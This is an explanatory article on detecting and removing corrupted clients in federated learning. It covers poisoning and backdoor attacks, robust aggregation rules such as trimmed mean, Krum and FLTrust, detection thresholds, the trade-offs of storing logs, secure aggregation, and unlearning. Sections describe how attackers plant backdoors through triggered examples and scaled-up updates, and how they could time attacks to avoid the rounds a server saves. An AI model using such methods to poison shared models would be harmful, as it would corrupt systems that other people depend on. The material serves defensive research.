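# Removing corrupted client data from federated models: detection, thresholds and unlearning

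## How a federated model gets corrupted, and why excluding a client does not undo it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only its update, the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with the photos and typed text on mobile phones in mind. Google has since used the technique for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank has used it to predict credit risk.

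Federated learning is designed so that the server cannot see the training data. So if a client's data are wrong or its owner is hostile, the server's only evidence is the numbers the client sends.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a global model with parameters $w_t$. It picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and arrives at its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference $\Delta_t^k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

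$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_t^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$, and the rounds repeat until the model stops improving. The server also has to trust the $n_k$ that each client reports.

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data send updates of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 for a single parameter. The average is 0.11, so the parameter moves by that much. If the fifth client sends 5.0 instead of 0.13, the average rises to about 1.08, and the formula places no limit on how far one client can shift it.

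The five honest numbers in that example are closer together than they would usually be in practice, because real clients have different data. A phone's data reflect one person's habits, and a hospital's data reflect its patients. Such data are called non-IID, meaning not "independent and identically distributed". If the clients' datasets were random draws from one common pool, the average loss $F_k(w)$ on client $k$'s data would equal, in expectation, the loss $f(w)$ on everyone's data. With non-IID data, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

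McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case of uneven client data from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. Training on a client that holds only 3s and 8s makes the model better at telling those digits apart but does nothing to keep it good at recognising a 1. That client's update will conflict with the update from a client holding 0s and 1s, though both clients are honest. Averaging the updates still worked, but the model needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the two-digit split, compared with 20 on shuffled data at the same settings. Because honest updates already disagree, an unusual update is weak evidence that a client's data is corrupted.

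### Where corruption comes from

The simplest source of corruption is wrong labels. For example, a clinic whose software has swapped two diagnosis codes follows the training procedure correctly but trains on mislabeled data. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) uses the term "unreliable" for honest clients with some low-quality data, and points out that their updates can look malicious. It warns against excluding these clients automatically, since they may hold examples of rare classes that few other clients have.

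Devices also fail because of crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) model these faults, together with deliberate attacks, as Byzantine failures, meaning that an affected machine may send arbitrary messages.

An attacker can corrupt the model by poisoning the training data and then letting training run normally. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys the variants. In label flipping, the attacker swaps chosen labels or shuffles them at random. In a more careful version, the attacker computes the mean feature vector of each class and flips labels between the classes whose means are closest, because the model confuses these most easily. Clean-label attacks leave the labels alone and alter the examples imperceptibly, though P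 V and colleagues consider them unfeasible when data are non-IID.

The attacker can also craft the model update directly instead of corrupting the training data. One well-known method, the Trim attack, uses optimisation to find the malicious updates that push the aggregated result as far as possible from where it would otherwise have gone. The clients sending these updates may be genuine ones that the attacker has compromised or fake ones that the attacker has enrolled (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *FedRecover*).

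The term "corrupted client" covers all of these cases because they all damage the model. The server often cannot tell them apart. For example, a clinic that swapped two codes by accident and an attacker who swapped the same codes on purpose can send identical updates.

### Visible damage and backdoors

Many attacks, known as untargeted, aim to make the model worse overall. They are noticeable because they raise the error rate on a held-out test set. Accidental faults often show up in the same way.

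A backdoor makes a model assign a label the attacker chose to inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Cao and colleagues describe the usual method. The attacker copies each example in a malicious client's dataset, embeds the trigger in the copy, changes its label to the chosen one, and adds it to the dataset. The client then trains as usual, so the model learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Before sending its update, the client multiplies it by a large factor so that its effect survives the averaging.

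Test accuracy is almost useless for detecting a backdoor, since ordinary test images carry no trigger. Researchers instead measure the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's label. They can do this because they planted the trigger themselves, whereas a server operator usually does not know what the trigger is.

### Robust aggregation limits harm without naming anyone

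The server can reduce the harm without finding out who caused it, by replacing the average with a statistic that outliers hardly move. Yin and colleagues analysed two such rules, both of which handle the model one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients' updates for that parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the $m$ values, drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of them, and averages the set $U_j$ that remains for parameter $j$:

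$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

In the five-client example with the rogue value of 5.0, the median is 0.11, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops one value at each end, so the rogue value no longer distorts the result.

Trimmed mean does not identify the attacker. It may discard a client's value for one parameter and keep it for the next, so at the end of the round the server has a model but does not know which clients were malicious. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) contrasts trimmed mean, which filters parts of updates using only the current round, with FLDetector, which removes whole clients after comparing each client's update with a prediction based on past rounds. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that rules like the median cannot fully remove the effect of malicious clients because those clients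 stay in the system.

Some damage gets through even in theory. Suppose $m$ clients hold $n$ examples each and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients are corrupted. Yin and colleagues show that, for strongly convex problems (those with a single, well-defined best solution), no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. More clients shrink the $1/\sqrt{nm}$ term. They do nothing for $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, the price of the corruption itself. Trimmed mean reaches this bound, so it is about as good as any rule can be in that setting.

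*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tests corrupted client shares from 0 to 35%. Below about 20%, plain averaging and trimmed mean both stayed near their clean accuracy. This suggests the attack was fairly mild, since a single unbounded update can badly distort a plain average. At 35%, accuracy with plain averaging had fallen to 0.32. Trimmed mean degraded more slowly until the corrupted share neared its trimming fraction of 0.30. Stronger attacks can defeat trimmed mean too. Cao and colleagues report that 40 malicious clients planted a backdoor on MNIST that reached an attack success rate of 1.00 with trimmed mean in place.

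The bigger worry is that these rules also ignore honest clients with unusual data. If the fifth client's value were 0.60 instead of 5.0, and came from an honest client that holds the only examples of some rare class, the median and the trimmed mean would still be 0.11. The model would learn nothing from that client on this parameter. Yin and colleagues' guarantees assume that all the data come from one distribution. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the robustness of these rules on heterogeneous data as unclear. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning across clients whose data differ, assumes that every participant is honest, to avoid having to tell corrupted clients from unusual ones.

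### Naming a client takes time

To exclude a corrupted client, the server first has to identify it. A detector scores each client and flags those that look suspect. Its false alarm rate is the share of honest clients it flags, and its miss rate is the share of corrupted clients it fails to flag.

A detector's miss rate is a share of the corrupted clients, and its false alarm rate is a share of the honest ones. Say 20 of 100 clients are corrupted and a detector flags 25 clients, 18 of them correctly. It misses 2 of the 20 corrupted clients, or 10%, and wrongly flags 7 of the 80 honest ones, or just under 9%. Yet 7 of the 25 flagged clients, or 28%, are honest. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports a false alarm rate above 10% for a weakened variant of its own method, which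 wrongly flagged at least eight honest clients. Published rates also depend on which clients count as honest. Flagging the clinic with the swapped codes is a false alarm in a study that looks only for attackers, but a correct detection in one that looks for anything harmful.

Detectors also tend to act late. A single odd update is weak evidence when honest updates vary widely, so many methods wait for a pattern. FLDetector, for instance, averages its suspicion score over a window of past rounds, which *FedSECA* (2024) set to ten. Cao and colleagues observe that by the time a detector has enough updates to identify malicious clients reliably, those clients have often already poisoned the model, as do Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*.

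Ten rounds is quick if every client takes part in every round. Phones do not. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, work out the consequence. If a client joins each round with probability $q$, the number of times $K$ that the server observes it over $T$ rounds follows a binomial distribution. Reliable detection needs roughly

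$$K \ge \frac{z^2 \sigma^2}{\|b\|^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in the detector's test, $b$ is the constant push that the corrupted client adds to its updates, and $z$ is a constant that grows as the tolerated error rates shrink. Take a participation rate of 4%. In 100 rounds the server expects to hear from a given client four times, and the chance of fewer than ten observations is above 99%. Ten observations take 250 rounds on average.

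Because $\|b\|^2$ is in the denominator, an attacker who halves the push also makes the server need four times as many observations. In Behfar and Mortier's simulations, attacks that drifted slowly over many rounds were the hardest to detect. A backdoor can go unnoticed for even longer, because nothing visibly fails until someone presents the trigger, possibly after the model is in use.

### What stays in the model after the client has gone

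Once the server has flagged a client, it can quarantine that client by no longer accepting its updates. This prevents new damage but does not undo existing damage, because every round starts from the result of the one before. If a client corrupted round 5, the honest clients in round 6 trained from corrupted parameters and sent different updates than they otherwise would have. By round 50, the corruption has affected many rounds of updates from honest clients.

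For the same reason, subtracting the bad client's own updates from the final model does not repair it. A little algebra shows what happens to the leftover. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the actual model and a clean one, from the moment the client leaves. Suppose that the retained clients, the ones still in the federation, each take one gradient step of size $\eta$ per round. Then, whichever of the two models they start from,

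$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature (the Hessian matrix) of their average loss between the two models. Where the loss curves sharply enough that $\eta$ times the curvature is 0.1, twenty rounds shrink the gap to 12% of its size. Where that product is 0.001, 98% of the gap is still there. If the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the gap grows. Continued honest training therefore repairs some of the damage and leaves the rest. A backdoor is a good candidate for the part that stays, since honest clients have no examples with the trigger and hence nothing that would correct it.

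Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, tested whether a client's influence fades by itself. They simulated 500 clients with 4% taking part per round, removed one client at round 50 of 100, and compared the model with one trained without that client from the start. When the clients' data were alike, the model still did better on the removed client's training data for all the remaining rounds, but when the data were heterogeneous, the difference disappeared within a few rounds. The experiment measured ordinary memorisation of an honest client's data, and a deliberately planted backdoor may not fade as fast. Jiang and colleagues note that attackers can insert backdoors within a few rounds and that the effect lasts for many more.

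The same survey shows how easily such influence escapes notice. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, including one client in training barely changed accuracy on the common test set (78.72%, against 79.37% without it), but raised accuracy on that client's own training data from 76.80% to 87.00%.

The dependable remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the removed clients. Rolling the model back to an earlier round is harder because the server does not know in which round the attack began, as Cao and colleagues point out, and returning to a point before the attack discards everything the federation learned afterwards. Retraining is also the usual benchmark for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen contributions no longer influence it. Methods that need less computation, such as FedRecover, aim to produce a model close to the retrained one. The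 retrained model's attack success rate is rarely exactly zero, since a clean model also makes mistakes. In the MNIST test with 40 malicious clients, it was 0.01.

Retraining also depends on accurate detection. A corrupted client that the detector missed will corrupt the new model as well, and excluding an honest client by mistake removes its examples of rare classes. Every retained client has to repeat the whole training process, and some may no longer be available. Avoiding full retraining generally means reusing the updates that clients sent the first time, but McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg on the view that the server has no reason to store updates once it has applied them.

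## Choosing which records to keep during training

If the server discards the updates, an operator who later wants to find a corrupted client or remove its influence has no record of what each client sent. So the operator has to choose what to record before anyone knows which client will cause trouble, or what kind.

### What each record makes possible

Suppose 100 clients train a model for 200 rounds, and every client takes part in every round. The model has ten million parameters, each stored in 4 bytes.

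| Record | Size | What the operator can do with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Participation: who took part in each round | 2.5 KB | Find the first round in which a flagged client could have affected the model |
| Decisions: which updates the server accepted, and with what weight | about 80 KB | Work out which updates entered the model |
| Scores: the detector's output for each client in each round | 80 KB | See whom a stricter or looser threshold would have flagged |
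| Global models, one per round | 8 GB | Return to an earlier round, or find out when a fault appeared |
| Client updates, one per client per round | 800 GB | Score clients again with a better detector, trace a failure to a client, estimate or remove a client's contribution |

The records in the top three rows take almost no resources to keep, so there is no good reason to skip them. The participation list is useful even if nobody knows when an attack began, because a global model from before a client's first round cannot contain that client's influence. At a participation rate of 4%, a client first appears in round 25 on average, so some early models are usually safe to return to.

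The filter's decisions matter because it may have rejected some of a corrupted client's updates during training. Those updates never entered the model, so subtracting them later would introduce a new error. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for vehicles that jointly learn to classify road surfaces, avoids this by adding an update to a client's record only if the server accepted it.

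### How much space the updates take

With $d$ parameters, $n$ clients taking part per round and $T$ rounds, the updates take up $4dnT$ bytes. In the example, one update is 40 MB, one round is 4 GB and 200 rounds are 800 GB. If the server keeps the updates from only every twentieth round, it stores ten rounds, or 40 GB.

Small models can produce large logs too. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose UnlearnGuard, a recovery method that stores every update, and report using up to 200 GB for a small network trained on MNIST. They trained with 100 clients for 2,000 rounds, so if the 200 GB is all updates at 4 bytes per parameter, the network had about 250,000 parameters. That is one fortieth the size of the example model, but training ran ten times as long. Wang and colleagues call the overhead manageable for modern servers, which is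 true of 200 GB. With the same clients and rounds, a model with ten million parameters would need 8 TB, and one with a billion would need 800 TB.

In the formula, $n$ is the number of clients that take part in a round, not the number enrolled. If only four of the 100 clients take part in each round, the complete log of 200 rounds is 32 GB, which is smaller than the thinned log with all 100 taking part. Thinning therefore saves the most when a few organisations train together in every round. With phones that rarely connect, it saves less and, as the next calculation shows, loses more.

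### Three ways to store less

With periodic check points, the server saves the global model and all the updates it received, but only in some rounds. FLForensics, the tracing method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, saves them every tenth round. It later uses the saved updates to compute influence scores, which estimate how much each client pushed the model towards a particular mistake. For CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 1,500 rounds, the 150 check points took up 15.22 GB. With 50 check points, the method still classified every client correctly. With ten, it identified all the malicious clients but also flagged three of the 80 honest ones (3.8%).

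In that test every client took part in every round, which is the easy case for check points. If 4% of clients take part in each round, the chance that ten check points contain no update from a given client is $0.96^{10}$, or 66%. The same paper's experiments with partial participation saved every round so that each malicious client would appear several times.

Malicious clients can also exploit a fixed schedule. If they know that the server saves every tenth round, they can send honest updates in those rounds and attack in the other nine. The paper tests clients that attack only some of the time, but not clients that avoid attacking in the saved rounds. The simplest countermeasure is to pick the rounds at random and keep them secret.

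Liu and Papadimitratos store a single vector for each client, the sum of all its accepted updates. If the server excludes a client, it scales that client's sum and subtracts it from the model. In the ten-million-parameter example, the sums take 4 GB regardless of how long training lasts. In their simulations, 20 of 100 vehicles took part in each of 60 rounds. For a network of about 43 MB, the running sums would take 4.3 GB, compared with 51 GB for the individual updates.

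The sum discards the weight that each update had in its round. Suppose a client sent an update of 1.0 in a round where the server averaged 10 accepted updates, and 0.2 in a round where it averaged 20. The client's direct contribution was $0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11$. Liu and Papadimitratos divide the whole sum by the average count, which gives $1.2/15 = 0.08$. They accept this error because they believe the exact version would require storing every update separately. That does not seem right, because the server knows the count when it adds each update, so it could divide first and keep a sum of weighted updates without extra storage.

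Storing only the sum of a client's updates also loses the update from each round, so the operator cannot run a new detector over the client's history or see when the client's behaviour changed. The operator cannot compute influence scores either, because they compare each update with the model as it stood in that round.

Nguyen and Pham (2026) shrink the summary much further in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*. For each client, the server keeps two scalars and one average update direction for the model's final classification layer. One of the scalars totals how closely the client's updates agreed with the global change. Rounds in which the loss is falling unusually fast count for more. With a final layer of 5,000 parameters, this would take about 20 KB per client. The record is the same whichever client the server later removes. The server uses it to choose which retained clients take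 part in a shorter retraining, and can't remove a client with the record alone. It picks clients whose updates agreed with the global model and did not resemble the removed client's. Nguyen and Pham report about 69% less communication than full retraining in tests where the server had to remove one client with flipped labels.

With a **short recent window**, the server keeps every update from the last few rounds and deletes older ones. Ten rounds of updates in the example take up 40 GB, the same as ten checkpoints. A window suits detectors that compare a client's new update with its recent ones. It is useless for a backdoor that someone discovers after deployment, because by then it holds only updates from the end of training.

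Wang and colleagues use a window of five rounds for one step of UnlearnGuard, which retrains the model while estimating the update each retained client would have sent. The server measures the distance between the estimate and each stored update in the client's window. It accepts the estimate only if the largest of these distances is no greater than the largest distance between any two updates in the window. Otherwise, it asks the client for a real update. The short window doesn't reduce storage, because it moves from the first round to the last during retraining, so the server still needs the complete history.

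An operator could store ten check points, a ten-round window, the running sums and every global model in 92 GB, about a ninth of the size of the full log. This seems a sensible default for a federation of this size, though nobody in this literature appears to have tested the combination.

Even a complete log of client updates is not enough to rebuild an accurate model without the clients' help. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that rebuilds the MNIST model from stored updates alone. Its error rate was between 85% and 90%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits, while retraining from scratch gave 5% to 7%. Clients had computed the stored updates for a different sequence of models, and the mismatch grows with every round.

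Some unlearning methods need no stored records. *FedCARE* (2026) divides the field into storage-based and storage-free methods, and criticizes storage-based methods because their logs grow with training length and participation. But a storage-free method often needs help from the client it removes. In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025), the departing client computes one more update and the server applies it with the sign flipped. That is reasonable when an honest client wants to leave, but an attacker being expelled has no reason to send a truthful update, so stored records are hard to do without when removing corrupted clients.

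### When the server sees only the sum

The server can keep any of these records only if it can read individual updates. Many federated systems are built to prevent that, because an update can reveal something about the client's data. They usually use secure aggregation, a protocol in which the server learns only the sum of the updates.

A common version works with masks that cancel. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 0.10, 0.12 and 5.0. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 4, then:

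- A sends $0.10 + 7 - 3 = 4.10$
- B sends $0.12 - 7 + 4 = -2.88$
- C sends $5.0 + 3 - 4 = 4.00$

The total is 5.22, the same as without masks, so the server gets the right average. But it cannot tell that C's value was the outlier, because C's masked number is close to A's. Real protocols draw masks from such a wide range that every message looks random.

Without access to individual client updates, the server loses most of the evidence that the rest of the process depends on. It cannot score or store the updates, or compute their median or trimmed mean. It still has the participation list and the global models, so the operator can go back to a global model from before a client's first round, provided that another method has identified that client.

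Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them, has the same effect. *Encryptability As a Coordinate Choice* (2026), which describes a protocol for training quantum neural networks on encrypted updates, states that the protocol's design makes poisoned updates undetectable and recommends it for vetted institutions. Vetting establishes who the clients are but not whether their data is correct, so the clinic with the swapped diagnosis codes would pass.

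Several designs are meant to recover part of the evidence. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two. PEAR computes similarity signals on encrypted updates and uses them to weight the clients. FedGT uses ideas from group testing, which originally meant pooling samples so that one test covers several people. As an illustration, suppose 100 clients are placed on a ten-by-ten grid and the server sees the sum of the updates in each row and each column. If one client is corrupted, one row and one column look wrong, and the corrupted client is where they cross. The server examines 20 sums instead of 100 updates. If two clients in different rows and columns are corrupted, the suspect rows and columns cross at four clients, two of whom are honest. Clients also lose some privacy, because a sum over ten clients hides each update less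 well than a sum over 100.

Another approach makes each client prove that its hidden update satisfies some rule, typically a limit on its size. *Armadillo* (2025), which presents a secure aggregation protocol with this kind of input validation, also analyses an earlier protocol called ACORN-robust. That protocol can also remove the contributions of clients that send malformed messages. With 1,000 clients and 40 neighbours each, its server has to perform 1.6 million elliptic-curve multiplications, which takes about 40 seconds. The server also has to go through extra rounds of messages, and the number of these grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Over 200 training rounds, the multiplications would take a little over two hours, which many operators could accept. Although a size limit would have caught the value of 5.0, its larger limitation is that it misses a client that trains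 normally on wrong labels, because that client's update is of normal size.

Encryption also changes how a client can be removed. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), the departing device keeps its own history, encrypts it and uploads it, and the server subtracts it without being able to read it. This moves the storage to the clients, but the server has to trust the device about what it contributed, and a hostile device could upload anything. *EFU* (2025) uses encryption to stop the server from altering updates, skipping them, or distinguishing unlearning updates from ordinary ones. It is meant to protect clients against a server that might ignore their request to leave, but it would also prevent the server from filtering out corrupted updates.

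Before training, an operator has to decide whether hiding individual updates from the server matters more than being able to identify a corrupted client. Keeping individual updates under strict access rules may be the better choice for a handful of hospitals under contract, but it is harder to justify for millions of phones.

### Proving that the log is genuine

A client may dispute the server's evidence for excluding it, and a log is weak evidence if the operator can edit it. Standard cryptography solves much of this problem with little overhead.

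If each client signs its updates with a private key, it cannot later deny having sent them, and the server cannot forge updates in its name. Signatures are useful only if clients have stable identities. Liu and Papadimitratos give vehicles short-lived pseudonyms that let the server link a vehicle's contributions across the rounds of one training process, and so lower its rating, but do not let it track the vehicle from one training process to another.

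The server can make later edits detectable by publishing a hash of each update as it arrives. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, that changes completely if any part of the data changes. Anyone who receives the update can recompute its hash and compare it with the published one. Hashes for all 20,000 updates in the example take 640 KB. If each round's entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, changing an old record invalidates every entry after it.

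Hashes show that the records did not change, but not that the server applied its own rules. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. Clients publish commitments to their updates, similar to the hashes above. The party that combines the updates then proves that it computed each similarity score correctly, applied the threshold for including or excluding updates, and averaged the rest properly. The proofs hide the individual updates, which clients were excluded, and how many. An outside auditor can therefore confirm that the server followed the rule but cannot see whom it affected, so a client that suspects unfair treatment needs another way to find out.

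Blockchain designs go further and remove the central server. A blockchain is a ledger that many parties hold copies of and extend by agreement. Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, point out that earlier ledger systems for federated learning, such as DeepChain and BLADE-FL, keep immutable records and reward or penalise participants but include no distinct method for detecting poison. FIDELIS adds one:

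1. Each client trains the initial model on a shared public dataset, records statistics of how the gradients move, and uses them to train an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector. The paper calls this detector a judge model.
2. The clients test one another's judge models on held-out public data, where a good detector should raise no alarm. They vote in encrypted form, and the judge model with the most votes wins.
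3. Every client runs every update through the winning judge model, and signs and publishes its verdicts. An update enters the average only if more than half of the clients accept it.

In experiments on classifying photos of cats and dogs, a quarter of the clients were malicious and flipped labels in 35% of their data. The judge model mostly caught 95 to 100% of these clients when training ran for at least six epochs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of corrupted clients caught with the share of flags that are correct, stayed around 70 to 75%. If both figures refer to the same rounds, then with 100 clients the system rejected roughly 15 to 21 of the 75 honest ones, or 20 to 29%. The global model stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% malicious clients. But the task has only two classes and the model was pretrained, so losing a fifth of the honest clients would do less harm than in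 a federation where some of them hold rare classes.

The design also needs a lot of storage and weakens privacy. Clients submit their full model parameters to the chain, so every client could read every other client's updates. If every client kept the whole ledger, a 100-client version of the running example would need 80 TB across all copies. Storing only hashes on the chain avoids both problems, but then somebody has to store the updates elsewhere.

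A log of this kind can establish which client sent an update and when, and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot prove that the data behind the update were sound. The clinic with the swapped codes can sign its update, publish the hash and pass every check. A ledger can also preserve a wrong verdict against an honest client. The verdicts depend on Carney and colleagues' assumptions that corrupted clients are a minority and that the public dataset is clean.

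### Stored updates as a privacy risk

Keeping a full log of updates weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) cites attacks in which one client reconstructs another's data from consecutive training updates. Someone with a log of individual updates would have much better data for such an attack.

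FLForensics argues that storing check points adds no risk if nobody breaks into the server, or if an attacker is there before training starts, since that attacker can copy the updates as they arrive. By this argument, the log adds risk only if the break-in happens after training. This is correct but not very reassuring, because a log for investigating late failures has to stay on the server long after training. The argument also leaves out a break-in partway through training, when a server without a log would have already deleted the earlier updates.

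Smaller records leak less information, but they still leak some. A running sum makes the individual rounds harder to distinguish. Nguyen and Pham's summary covers only the final layer, which they chose because it is sensitive to differences between clients' data, so it probably reveals something about which classes a client holds.

The stored records can leak even if nobody breaks in. The probing attack applies to systems that keep a large pretrained feature extractor fixed and update only a simple linear classifier. In these systems, the server stores a compact statistical summary of the training data. A participating client repeatedly submits changes whose effect it knows and observes how the classifier changes, until it can work out the server's summary. It can then recover the aggregate that the server deleted for a sample, a class or a whole client. Other attacks, which the same paper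 cites, compare the model before and after a deletion to learn about the person whose data was removed.

Erasure requests make the conflict sharper, because removing a client properly tends to require past updates that the server has kept, and the client wants those same updates deleted afterwards. Nguyen and Pham cite the right to be forgotten in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as one reason for unlearning. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, notes the same tension for methods that roll back a client's contributions, which need accurate logs whose storage can raise privacy questions.

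When a client asks for erasure, the server can use the client's records to remove its influence and then delete them. If the client is under suspicion, the operator should finish scoring it first, because otherwise an attacker could destroy the evidence by asking for erasure. Deleting the client's own records still leaves traces of its influence in the saved global models and in the other clients' updates from every round after it joined, since those clients trained from a model it had influenced. To remove these traces, the operator would have to delete or recompute those models and updates as well, and could no longer investigate other clients in those rounds.

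Nothing written to an immutable ledger can be deleted, which is another reason to store only hashes there. After the server deletes an update, its hash still shows that the client sent something in that round, but nobody can check any more whether flagging the client was justified.

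## Scoring clients while training is under way

If the server can read individual updates, it can score every client in every round and flag those whose scores stand out. A score can compare a client's update with the other clients' updates, a reference computed by the server, or the client's own past updates, or it can use the results of the client's model on test data. Each method relies on an assumption about honest clients that sometimes fails.

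Two parameters are enough to show this. Suppose the second parameter matters mostly for a rare class, and seven clients send updates in one round:

- Five ordinary honest clients send (1, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3), (1.1, 0.1), (1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1).
- An honest client that holds most of the rare examples sends (0.1, 1).
- A corrupted client sends (0.8, −0.6). It goes along with the ordinary clients on the first parameter and pushes the second one the wrong way.

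The six honest updates average (0.83, 0.33). Including the corrupted one changes the average to (0.83, 0.20), so the model learns the rare class more slowly than it should.

### Distance to the other updates

Krum, a rule from 2017, scores an update by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The server first has to guess $f$, the number of corrupted clients. With $n$ clients in the round, client $i$'s score is

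$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ clients whose updates lie closest to client $i$'s. A low score means that the update has many close neighbours. Krum takes the single update with the lowest score as the result of the whole round, and a variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. The proof that Krum works requires $2f+2 < n$, so the corrupted clients have to be a minority.

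In the example, with $f = 1$, each client's score is the sum of its four smallest squared distances. The ordinary clients score between 0.07 and 0.19, the corrupted client 2.58, and the honest client with rare data 5.33. Multi-Krum would drop the highest-scoring client, which is the honest one with rare data, and average the other six, including the corrupted one. The second parameter then moves by only 0.07, compared with 0.20 under plain averaging, so the detector makes the result worse here.

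Krum itself would pick the update (1, 0.2) and ignore the other six clients, including four ordinary ones. This limits attacks but greatly reduces accuracy. In a 2025 test by Dou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where attackers planted a backdoor and enlarged their updates, Krum held the attack success rate to 0.08, but the model's accuracy was 0.67. One of the team's own methods reached an accuracy of 0.81 with an attack success rate of 0.03.

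Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, object that distance-based rules require the operator to know the number of attackers in advance or to assume that it stays below some share. Operators rarely know this number. A distance over millions of parameters can also hide a large change to a few of them, because small differences in the rest make up most of the total.

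### Direction compared with a reference

Cosine similarity ignores the size of an update and measures only its direction. For a client's update $\Delta_i$ and a reference update $\Delta_0$, it is

$$c_i = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}$$

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

*FLTrust* (2020) scores clients against a reference update that the server computes itself. The server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it each round to get the reference $\Delta_0$. A client's trust score is $\max(0, c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between its update and $\Delta_0$, so clients whose updates point away from the reference get no weight. The server then rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$, so that clients gain nothing by sending enormous updates,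 and takes the average weighted by trust.

Take (1, 0.2) as the reference in the example. The scores so far are:

| Client | Update | Krum score (low is good) | Cosine with (1, 0.2) (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary clients | near (1, 0.2) | 0.07 to 0.19 | above 0.99 |
| Honest, rare data | (0.1, 1) | 5.33 | 0.29 |
| Corrupted | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Any cut-off that flags the corrupted client must be above 0.67, so it also flags the honest client with rare data. FLTrust's own cut-off of zero flags neither. It gives the corrupted client 11% of the total weight and the honest client with rare data 5%, compared with 14% each under equal weighting.

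The outcome depends almost entirely on the reference. If the root dataset contains many examples of the rare class, so that the reference is (0.8, 0.6), the honest client's cosine is 0.68 and the corrupted client's is 0.28, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates them. But to build such a dataset, the server's operator has to know which rare classes exist and have clean examples of them.

*FLTrust* reports that a small root dataset is enough to resist a large fraction of malicious clients across six datasets, even when the attackers adapt to the defence. Dou and colleagues call the need for a root dataset unrealistic, since the server can't know the overall distribution of the clients' data. In their CIFAR-10 test, FLTrust classified 82% of clients correctly when nobody was attacking and 70% under an adaptive attack. A detector that flagged nobody would also have scored 70% under attack, because 30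 of the 100 clients were malicious. These results call for some caution, since Dou and colleagues tested FLTrust as a competitor to their own method.

### Clusters of similar updates

A server can score clients without a reference by looking for a group of similar updates. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates and passes the distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without needing the number of groups in advance. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients and rejects every update outside it. It then shrinks any update longer than the median to the median length and adds a little random noise to weaken any backdoor that remains.

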